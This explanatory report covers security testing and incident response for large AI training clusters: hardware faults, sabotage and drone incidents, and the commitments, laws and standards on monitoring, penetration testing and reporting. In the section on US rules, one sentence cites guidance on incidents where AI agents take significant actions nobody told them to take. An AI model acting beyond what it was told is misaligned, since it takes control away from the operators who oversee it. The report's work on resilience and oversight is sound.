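# Security testing and emergency response for AI compute infrastructure

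## How an AI computing cluster is built and what can go wrong

Companies train and run large AI models on computing clusters, which connect thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres through a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single job. Security testing and emergency response involve learning how a cluster can fail and restoring it when it does. Operators monitor the hardware, deliberately cause faults and stage attacks to see what happens, and plan for emergencies ranging from a failed chip to a network intrusion or a fire in the building.

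An operator can have a lot to lose at a single site. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company filings, estimates that the eight-building campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of about $31 billion. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists targets besides the machines, including model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data and unpublished algorithms. It names hostile states and insiders as the likely attackers.

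### From the chip outward

The basic unit of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators are installed in servers called nodes. Each node typically holds eight accelerators, along with its own ordinary processors, memory and network cards. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account by the Korean software company Lablup of a training run it supported, describes a cluster of 63 such nodes, or 504 accelerators. Newer designs arrange accelerators differently. *Hardware*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its GB200 system, describes a rack of 18 thin servers with four accelerators each. Nine trays of switches connect all 72 accelerators closely enough for software to treat them as one large machine.

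The fabric is the high-speed network that joins accelerators and nodes so that they can work on one job. Its delay grows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that has to span several buildings. Compared with the delay between accelerators in the same rack, the delay is seven times as long between neighbouring racks and thirty times as long between buildings. Engineers therefore place close together the parts of a job that exchange data most often.

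Nodes also need storage for training data and especially for checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, containing the weights and other state the training software needs to resume an interrupted run. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Keeping many checkpoints within easy reach helps with recovery, but protecting the model from theft calls for few copies and strong access controls.

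Scheduling software decides which job gets which nodes. It has to give a training job all the nodes it requests or none, because a 60-node job that received only 59 would hang while setting up its communications and leave those 59 idle. The scheduler on Lablup's cluster makes such a job wait until 60 nodes are free. Because the job needs all 60, three of the cluster's 63 nodes are spares.

The management plane consists of the controllers, networks and software that administrators use to configure, update and restart machines, and is separate from the work the machines do. Its characteristic component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, a reference design for a newer rack, puts the BMCs and the switches' management ports on a separate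 low-speed network. An intruder who took over the management plane could restart or reprogram many machines at once, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management plane can cascade across a cluster.

Clusters differ in how fully they separate their networks. Lablup's cluster has physically distinct networks for computing, storage and management. NVIDIA's design relies partly on logical separation, in which switches keep different traffic apart on shared equipment. This saves money, but the traffic stays separate only as long as the switches are configured correctly.

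Most large clusters also contain data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor and operating system. In NVIDIA's racks, as ServeTheHome explains, the DPU carries traffic to storage and the outside world, while accelerators exchange data with each other over the fabric. A cloud company can enforce its rules on the DPU, where a customer who controls the server's own operating system should be unable to change them. This helps provide tenant isolation, which keeps one customer of shared infrastructure from seeing or affecting another. Isolation is also needed on the fabric, in storage, and between successive users of the same node. When a customer hands back a node, nothing should remain in its memory or its firmware (the software built into a device) that could expose that customer or harm the next.

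The cluster also depends on the building's power and cooling. One GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and NVIDIA fits it with eight 33-kilowatt power shelves so that it can keep running on half of them. Liquid flowing through metal plates cools the processors and accelerators, fans cool the rest, and sensors detect leaks. The building's cooling plant, fire suppression and door controls also depend on computers. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says that an attacker who compromised those systems could in effect shut down every server in the building.

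### Why one failure can stop the whole job

Training repeats the same step many times. Each accelerator works on its share of the data, or its slice of the model, and computes how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results over the fabric, update the weights and begin the next step. Training is usually synchronous, so no accelerator can continue until all the results have arrived. A single slow accelerator therefore delays thousands of others, and if one fails, the whole job stops and has to resume from the last checkpoint.

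Size makes this worse in a simple way. If each node fails independently, once every *T* days on average, a job on *N* nodes suffers an interruption every *T*/*N* days. Take a node that fails once in 1,000 days, which sounds reliable enough. A job on 100 of them runs for ten days between interruptions, and a job on 2,000 of them runs for twelve hours. (Salpekar and colleagues report rates that work out at several interruptions a day on a large Meta job.)

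Checkpoints limit the work lost to a failure, but saving them takes time. A standard rule of thumb, the Young/Daly model, sets the best interval between checkpoints at roughly √(2*SM*), where *S* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With a one-minute save and a failure every twelve hours, the best interval is about 38 minutes. Each failure then destroys an average of 19 minutes of work, or some 5,000 accelerator-hours across 16,000 accelerators, not counting the time spent finding the cause. The model assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, which is only approximately true in practice.

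Finding the cause is often the hard part. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, divides recovery into checkpointing, diagnosis and restart, and explains why the middle stage is difficult when no component reports an error:

- In a hang, the job stops. If one machine never joins an exchange of data, all the others wait for it, and a healthy machine may be the first to report a timeout.
- A straggler is a machine that still works, but slowly. Every machine that waits for it looks slow as well.
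- Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error signal. Once the accelerators have added the wrong number into a shared total, the total no longer shows where it came from.

Corruption can also get into checkpoints, so the newest one may be the wrong one to restore. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a more visible form of corruption, in which a failing node produces NaN ("not a number") values while the run continues. The remedy is to check every worker's results for NaNs, stop the run when one appears, and relaunch with a spare node in place of the bad one. This check would miss values that are wrong but plausible. Testing a suspect machine by itself may also miss the fault because, as Wang notes, some defects appear only under the workload that triggered them.

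Some jobs are less fragile. Salpekar and colleagues propose training several replicas of the model side by side, so that a failure stops one replica while the others continue. Serving a finished model to users is even less fragile, because each copy needs far fewer accelerators and other copies can take over its requests.

### Accidents, attacks and disasters

Problems in a cluster can come from an accidental fault, a deliberate attack or a physical disaster, and these can look much the same from the control room at first.

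Things can go wrong even when no part is broken. On Lablup's cluster, starting a training run across 60 nodes once took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, because the nodes together sent more small, scattered reads than the storage system could handle. The problem had not appeared in trials on two to four nodes.

Sabotage can also show up as delay. In 2024 ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, sued a former intern for allegedly attacking its model training by manipulating code (Mo and Goh, 2024, Reuters). According to People Matters, the alleged methods included random delays and terminated jobs, and the company found them only after repeated disruptions led to an internal review. The intern denied wrongdoing during the investigation, and ByteDance called rumours about the size of its losses "seriously exaggerated".

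When drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, the company reported only a "localized power issue" in its first notice to customers, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026).

Monitoring records effects, such as a machine that no longer answers, a step that takes too long or a loss of power, and many different causes can produce the same effects. Synchronous training makes the cause even harder to identify because one machine's problem affects the whole job. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "adverse event" for any event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. Deciding whether a security event is also a security incident often takes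 further analysis.

Misjudging the cause of a failure can make the damage worse because different causes need different responses. If a chip is faulty, it is usually best to swap in a spare node and restart quickly. If there is an intruder, a quick restart may wipe the evidence and leave the stolen password working. If the building has lost power, a spare node in the same building won't help. The categories also overlap. A drone strike is deliberate but leaves the operator with a disaster to manage, and an intruder who attacks the cooling controls could damage the hardware.

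### Who is responsible for what

Often no single company can see or fix all of this. At Abilene, Crusoe builds the data centre (Crusoe, 2025), and Oracle delivers the NVIDIA racks and runs its cloud service on them. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility, and OpenAI as the user of the chips. Elsewhere, a neocloud, which is a cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators, may fill Oracle's role.

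Each firm is usually responsible for what it controls. The building's owner or operator handles power, cooling, fire protection and physical access. The cloud company runs the nodes, the fabric and the management plane, and isolates its customers from one another. The AI developer is responsible for its own code, accounts and checkpoints, and for noticing when a training run goes wrong. The chip maker writes the firmware and its patches, but someone else has to install them, which may mean interrupting the developer's job.

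A single emergency can involve several of these organisations. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. The cooling system belonged to the facility, the idle servers belonged to Oracle, and OpenAI had the use of the computing time. Tom's Hardware also reported strain between Oracle and Crusoe over reliability, though both companies said they were working together well. On Lablup's cluster, the application's logs showed the slow start-up, but each node's storage traffic looked normal. The delay made sense only after Lablup, the cloud operator, the model developer, the chip maker and the storage supplier put their measurements on one timeline.

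Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts spell out the division of responsibilities, including who may act on whose behalf. A contract might let the provider shut down a service immediately to contain an attack, or require it to ask first. A provider can sometimes spot an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them. It also has privileged access to their systems, so a dishonest employee or a break-in at the provider puts those systems at risk.

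### The response cycle

When most incidents ended within a day or two, NIST's older guidance treated incident response as a cycle that a separate team ran occasionally. Nelson and colleagues instead treat it as continuous work, because recovery now often takes weeks or months and lessons should reach people before it ends. For a computing cluster, this work consists of monitoring, testing, containment, recovery and review.

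Monitoring relies on telemetry, the measurements, logs and error codes that machines report. Lablup collects it from every node every 30 seconds, covering the accelerators, operating system, network and scheduler. This broad coverage matters because the accelerators' own error codes miss some faults, such as a network card that drops out or a chip that slows down without failing. The time to detect is how long the operator takes to discover an incident after it starts.

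Testing is meant to reveal weaknesses before an emergency does. Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the system detects and handles it. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break in. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible meet to talk through their response to an invented emergency.

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or revoking credentials. On a training cluster, isolating one node can stop thousands of accelerators, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates the decision. Recovery means restoring service on sound machines from a checkpoint that the operator has reason to trust. Recovery time runs from the interruption to the return of normal service. In the review, the operator works out what happened and changes equipment, procedures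 or contracts accordingly.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Operating records come from clusters doing real work, so they can show which parts fail, how often, and how long repairs take. They include only what monitoring detected, so they may show no problem even when corruption or an intrusion has occurred.

Controlled experiments, including fault injection and laboratory attacks, avoid that difficulty because the experimenter knows what went wrong and when. However, a method that works on a few machines may fail on thousands, as the storage trouble on Lablup's cluster illustrates. A successful laboratory attack proves that a weakness exists, but not that anyone could reach it in a well-run data centre.

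Security audits examine the actual settings of a working cluster, including mistakes that researchers would not think to reproduce in a laboratory, but the findings cover only one site at one time. Exercises test people more than machines, and can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to cut off a customer. A tabletop discussion cannot show that a checkpoint will load.

Case reports cover real emergencies, with the confusion and pressure that exercises lack. Most of their detail comes from the companies involved, which choose what to publish, and incidents that never became public are missing.

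## What commitments, laws and standards require

Most security rules predate large AI clusters, and most AI rules concern models rather than the machines that run them. The plainest statement that an AI company should monitor its infrastructure, test it with deliberate attacks and prepare for emergencies is Commitment IV of the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen Chinese companies signed the commitments in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and companies belonging to two state telecoms groups. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

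### A Chinese pledge to monitor, test and respond

In the first sentence of Commitment IV, the companies promise to develop "robust capabilities for monitoring and protecting" the software and hardware used in AI deployments. Read narrowly, "deployments" covers the servers that answer users' requests but not training clusters, which hold the unreleased models and run the largest jobs. A broader reading fits better with Commitment I, which extends risk management to the whole life of an AI system, including development. The promise sets no minimum level of monitoring on either reading. Lablup's practice of collecting data from every node every 30 seconds would satisfy it, and checking a dashboard once a week arguably would too.

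The companies promise "regular and dynamic" penetration tests that simulate potential risks. They also promise to identify and report weaknesses in the infrastructure and assess the resulting risks. "Regular" could mean every month or every three years. The commitment does not define "dynamic", though presumably the tests should change as systems and threats do. It does not set the scope of the tests either, so a company could test its public website every quarter and never test its baseboard management controllers. A company could also use its own staff as testers. The commitment does not specify who should receive reports of weaknesses, and it does not require companies to repair them.

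A penetration test is also only one way to simulate an emergency. It can show whether an intruder could reach the management plane, but not whether a training job resumes properly after a switch fails. A company could therefore meet the literal terms of this promise without ever injecting a hardware fault.

The last sentence commits the companies to an incident response mechanism with emergency procedures, clear assignment of responsibility, and improvements after each incident. This is a fair outline of the response cycle, but it omits rehearsals, recovery time targets, and any duty to tell customers or the authorities. Assigning responsibility is also harder for some signatories than for others. Alibaba and Huawei run their own clouds, but a startup that rents its accelerators needs its provider's permission to test the management plane, and its emergency procedures are limited by its contract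 with that provider.

The companies also did not agree to prove their compliance or face penalties for breaches. CAICT did ask signatories to describe their progress by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluation. Concordia AI saw this as a sign of serious intent but noted that the commitments had no binding enforcement. There is some precedent in China for such promises turning into law. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that the alliance's working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that their recommendations became a basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

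In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched a successor text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added international cooperation and more on the misuse of advanced AI. After seven months, Commitment IV was almost word for word the same and still specified no test frequency or scope. CAICT announced that it would work with signatories on disclosure and on testing and verification, which could eventually provide the missing proof.

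### Other voluntary commitments

The best-known international counterpart is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain what they would do as a model approached them. Their main security promise was to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to red-team their models and systems (attack them as an adversary would) and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

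The two sets of promises overlap a good deal. Singer finds language so close that the Chinese text was probably modelled on the Seoul one, but also finds that the Chinese text is more comprehensive on the security of data and infrastructure, where Seoul concentrates on red lines for dangerous capabilities. For a computing cluster that difference matters. A company could honour the Seoul promise by locking up its weights and still have no plan for a failed cooling system. (Compliance is a separate matter, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as patchy worldwide for the Seoul commitments.)

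The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, identifies two dangers to computing infrastructure, the malicious consumption of computing resources and the spread of threats across boundaries between parts of the infrastructure. The countermeasures include running computing platforms safely enough to keep service uninterrupted, protecting platforms that host many models, and considering the supply chain for chips, software and tools. Operators should also track hardware and software vulnerabilities and repair them promptly. The framework goes further than Commitment IV by including continuity of service and a duty to repair, but it is guidance and also has no test schedule.

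TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the main changes as keeping AI under human control and managing risk throughout a system's life, rather than changes to do with computing infrastructure. The new version does, however, discuss the electricity, land and water that computing infrastructure consumes when companies build it in a disorderly way, which is a new topic. Other Chinese guidance divides the response to an AI emergency into four phases.

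### Laws about infrastructure

Binding duties come from two bodies of law that developed separately. Cybersecurity law applies to companies that run clouds and data centres, whatever the machines are used for. AI law applies to companies that develop powerful models and does not depend on where the machines are.

The most detailed infrastructure law is the European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large providers of cloud and data centre services. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, and several were late. An EU regulation from the same month turns the directive's general duties into specific requirements for these companies. They must monitor and log activity on their networks. They must have a policy on security testing, use a risk assessment to decide which tests they need and how often, document the results, and act on critical findings.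 They must also test their continuity and recovery plans at planned intervals and practise restoring from backups.

Those rules still let the company decide how often to test, but it has to write down its choice and the reasons for it, and a regulator can ask to see both. Commitment IV doesn't require this record or provide for a regulator to request it.

After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if a cloud service is completely down for more than 30 minutes, or if a data centre has any complete outage, more than an hour of reduced availability, or a breach of physical access. Incidents count even if no attack caused them, so if the winter weather that disrupted cooling at Abilene had hit a commercial data centre in the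 EU, the operator would probably have had to report it.

NIS2 has a gap that particularly affects AI companies. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes from the definition of a data centre service. When a developer rents a cluster in Europe, the data centre's operator therefore has NIS2 duties, but a developer that builds its own data centre may have none for that facility unless the directive covers it for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

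The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close that gap in the UK. As introduced in Parliament in November 2025, it would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. AI training sites such as Abilene, which has hundreds of megawatts, far exceed both thresholds. Operators would have to take proportionate measures to manage risk, notify the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill does not explicitly require penetration tests, and it leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

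India's deadline is much shorter. Directions issued in April 2022 by CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, require data centres, service providers and other companies to report listed types of incident within six hours of noticing them. The list includes attacks on servers, cloud systems and, unusually for 2022, systems related to AI and machine learning. Companies must also keep their logs for 180 days and synchronise their clocks to official time, which helps investigators establish the order of events when an intrusion spans hundreds of nodes. The directions do not require testing, but CERT-In's separate 2025 audit guidelines call for a security audit at least once a year.

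Six hours is a short reporting deadline for a training cluster, because the operator may still be working out whether a stalled job reflects a bad chip or an intruder. A report made that early is likely to contain little beyond notice that something is wrong. It still helps an agency that receives similar reports from several companies on the same morning, but writing it takes staff away from containment when they are busiest.

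China's binding deadlines for reporting incidents are even shorter, and they are separate from the industry's pledges. Under national rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours.

The United States has no comparable federal regime for data centres. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the fact that the industry is not designated as critical infrastructure under the national security memorandum that triggers federal coordination. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to attacks on them. (The UK gave its data centres that status in 2024.) A 2022 federal law will require critical infrastructure companies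 to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours once the government completes the rule that puts it into effect. The rule was still pending in September 2026, with key details uncertain (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). How far it applies to AI data centres will depend on the final text.

### Laws about models

The EU's AI Act is mainly about models, but Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also covers infrastructure. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty rests on the developer even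 when another company owns the servers, so a developer that rents them has to obtain adequate protection through its contract.

Article 55 does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers physical security and insiders as well as cyberattacks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company that signs the code sets a security goal stating which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups that are not states. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, so it largely decides whether to include hostile states.

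The chapter's appendix on security is the closest thing in AI law to Commitment IV, and it is much more specific. Its recommended measures include red-team tests of networks and facilities, independent outside reviews where a company's own expertise is insufficient, tools that detect intrusions across networks and devices, and a team to handle incidents and recovery. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The appendix focuses on preventing the theft of unreleased weights and contains little about keeping a cluster running after an accident.

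The Code also sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A signatory must report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. It has ten days if someone has died and fifteen for other serious harm. The shortest deadlines apply to events that could still be spreading, so a serious infrastructure disruption must be reported sooner than a death.

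These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and can now request information, demand access to a model, require risk mitigation and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies.

In the United States, these duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test of the infrastructure, but it does require companies to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says it conducts penetration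 tests every year, those otherwise voluntary tests become a legal duty, which gives the company a reason to keep its framework vague.

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and does not list a fire that destroys a training cluster.

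New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027, with published frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits could cover security tests of the infrastructure, depending on what each developer has promised to do.

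*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills, monitoring and notification of the government for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take.

| Rule | Who must comply | Is infrastructure testing required? | First report due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
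| NIS2 (infrastructure) | Medium-sized and large cloud and data centre companies in the EU | Yes, as often as their risk assessment indicates | 24 hours | National authorities |
| UK bill, 2025 version (infrastructure) | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if in-house | No specific test | 24 hours | Regulators, chiefly Ofcom |
| CERT-In directions (infrastructure) | Data centres, service providers and other companies in India | Not in the directions | 6 hours | CERT-In |
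| EU AI Act with its Code (models) | Developers of models with systemic risk | The Code recommends red-team tests of networks and facilities | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| California, New York and Illinois laws (models) | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the largest | Only if the company's own framework includes it | California 15 days, New York 72 hours | State authorities, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

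If an intruder copies unreleased weights from a rented cluster in the EU and nobody gets hurt, the cloud company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours. If the developer has signed the Code, it must also report to the AI Office within five days. Nobody has to report the incident to California, even if the developer has its headquarters there. If a cooling failure stops the same cluster for two days, the cloud company and the building's operator may both have to report, but the developer probably doesn't, even though it has lost two days of training.

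All these deadlines run from discovery or awareness of an incident, and none of the laws sets a maximum time to detect one. A company with good monitoring will have more incidents to report than one with poor monitoring, and no deadline begins for an operator that never notices an intruder.

### What general security standards require

Where the law calls for "adequate" or "proportionate" measures, companies usually turn to established standards to show what that means. Five are especially relevant here:

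- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve, such as detecting attacks and restoring service.
- NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, meaning specific safeguards. US federal agencies must use it, and cloud companies that sell to them have to meet a version of it.
- ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing security. Outside auditors certify companies against it.
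- SOC 2 is a report in which an accountancy firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American accountants' institute.
- The AI Controls Matrix, which the industry group Cloud Security Alliance released in 2025, extends the group's cloud controls to AI and divides them among cloud companies, model developers and others.

All five cover monitoring broadly. The Cybersecurity Framework covers networks, hardware, software, staff activity, outside suppliers and the physical environment. ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on monitoring networks and systems for anomalous behaviour. But the five focus mostly on attackers and outages. None of them, for example, requires comparing accelerators' results to detect silent data corruption. A cluster could log every administrator's login and pass its audit, yet train for a week on incorrect results.

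Standards are less consistent on penetration testing. SP 800-53 has a control that requires it, but the organisation decides how often to test and which systems to cover. The control is only in the baseline for high-impact systems, so an organisation that classes its cluster as moderate-impact can leave it out. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on managing vulnerabilities and on testing software during development, but it does not explicitly require penetration tests. SOC 2 gives them as one example of how a company might evaluate its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance has the firmest provision, a control for periodic tests by independent third parties.

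The standards add a lot to what Commitment IV covers on response and recovery. SP 800-53 includes an incident response plan, tests of that plan and of the plan for restoring service, and checks that backups are reliable. The Cloud Security Alliance's controls include exercising continuity and disaster plans every year. SOC 2 also has a criterion on testing recovery plans, but it belongs to the availability section, which companies can leave out of the report because only the security section is compulsory. The Cybersecurity Framework includes verifying the integrity of backups before restoring from them, which is particularly useful for AI training. For a training job, that means checking that the newest checkpoint does not contain the corruption or tampering that caused the emergency.

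A certificate or report applies only to the systems the company includes in its scope. For example, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for a cloud company's customer accounts and offices does not cover the controllers on its accelerator nodes. A customer has to read the scope statement as well as the certificate, and should ask how the auditor tested the security controls.

### Where the standards fit AI clusters badly

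The Foundation for American Innovation went through the most widely used standards, these five among them, to find where their assumptions break down in an AI training centre. It compared what each standard takes for granted about a site's architecture, the points where operators can enforce security, and what they can observe. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings their designers had in mind and that many of their controls still apply, but that nobody designed them for AI training. It identified six gaps:

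- Conventional defences concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. Most traffic in a training cluster passes between its own machines, over a fabric that has no natural point for inspection.
- The standards don't treat the management plane as the exceptional target it is.
- Accelerators, network cards, DPUs and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust. With so few suppliers, buyers have little leverage to demand better security.
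- The standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering with them.
- Monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may be unable to keep up with the volume of data, and the cost of idle accelerators complicates decisions about containment.
- Sophisticated states might attack power and cooling controls, or pick up information from the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such signals.

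For the near term, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators start from the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53, treat the management plane as their most sensitive network, and write response plans for AI-specific events, such as theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. It also recommends that they plan for intruders who stay hidden for a long time and for long recoveries.

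The analysis compared documents, so it can show that a standard fits a cluster poorly but not how secure actual clusters are. A well-run company may have closed several of these gaps on its own. The analysis also assumes a site with one owner and one tenant that only trains models. Abilene, where Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI have different roles, doesn't match that description, and neither does a neocloud that rents the same nodes to successive customers. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that other ownership models and uses multiply the problems, so its six gaps are better read as a minimum.

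Some gaps are narrower than others. SP 800-53 already has controls for backups, firmware integrity and electromagnetic leakage, though no baseline includes the leakage control. But nothing obliges an AI company to select these controls and apply them to the right equipment. The gap for the fabric is harder to close, because a control that requires inspecting internal traffic is of little use if no equipment can inspect that traffic at full speed.

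### Adapting old standards or writing a new one

That difference largely explains the debate over what to do next. One approach is to write an overlay, which specifies which controls in an existing catalogue, such as SP 800-53, apply to a particular kind of system and how. An overlay for AI clusters could, for example, fill in the two blanks in the penetration testing control with "every six months" and "the management plane and the software that configures the fabric".

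Overlays are quick to introduce because auditors already know the controls, companies can reuse evidence they collect for other purposes, and nobody has to spend years rebuilding agreement on basics such as passwords and logs. NIST's overlay for high-performance computing is a close precedent, since AI clusters borrow much of their design from scientific supercomputers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July 2026, reports that the high-performance computing community has received the overlay well. The Foundation for American Innovation favours overlays as the main route to standardisation, but describes its own recommendations as a stopgap until a dedicated standard exists.

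Supporters of a dedicated standard argue that adapting existing rules would not be enough, because AI data centres are too distinctive and too attractive to hostile states. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that NIST develop such a standard with the defence and homeland security departments. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A new standard could include controls that no catalogue yet contains, such as enforcement points inside the network fabric, and could treat the building, the cluster and the model as one system. It would take longer than adapting existing rules, and if it described today's racks in detail, it might be out of date by the time it was published.

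Either kind of document could remain voluntary or become compulsory. RAND, a research organisation, says that competitive pressure and inconsistent practices cast doubt on self-regulation, but that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

For testing and emergency response, overlays look like a better first step than a new standard, because most of the necessary controls already exist and lack only a frequency, a scope and a list of equipment. The case for a new standard is strongest for the fabric, where the controls still have to be invented.

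Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to have a first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), for an overlay on predictive AI. The project has since changed its name, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In late October NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the concept paper and the outline. It also listed five planned uses, from chat assistants to teams of agents, none of which is a data centre. The nearest is a set of controls for AI developers.

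NIST's companion project applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held working sessions on the draft in spring 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

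The draft by Guo and Tomlinson comes closest to a standard for AI clusters. They write that established standards and guidelines specifically for AI data centre security are lacking. They cover hardware failures and attacks together, which the general standards rarely do. They recommend extensive logging, monitoring of how users and machines communicate, spare hardware, and software that recovers automatically from checkpoints. They also describe how to recompute only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed, so that the job doesn't have to return to a checkpoint. They warn that point-in-time audits are poorly suited to systems that change constantly, and they favour automated logging in real time.

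These are recommendations to build on, and they don't set test frequencies or recovery times. Guo and Tomlinson also limit the draft to the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort.

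## What operating records show about detecting hardware faults

Guo and Tomlinson prefer continuous automated logging to occasional audits, but logging helps only if it catches problems. The best evidence on whether it does comes from hardware faults, because they happen daily on large clusters and several companies have published records of them.

### From a sensor reading to a restarted job

Sensors on the accelerator measure its temperature, power draw and clock speed, and counters track memory errors. The memory stores extra bits, called error-correcting code (ECC), that let the chip repair a single wrong bit and detect many larger errors. If a serious error occurs, the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the accelerator) writes a numbered message called an XID code to the system log. NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors* lists the company's tools for collecting this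 information, including DCGM, which monitors accelerators across a cluster.

Other programs copy the readings to a central database. Lablup ran four of them on each node and gathered 751 metrics. A simple rule then raises an alarm when a certain code appears or a reading crosses a threshold. A subtler rule compares each node with the others, which suits training because all the nodes do much the same work at once.

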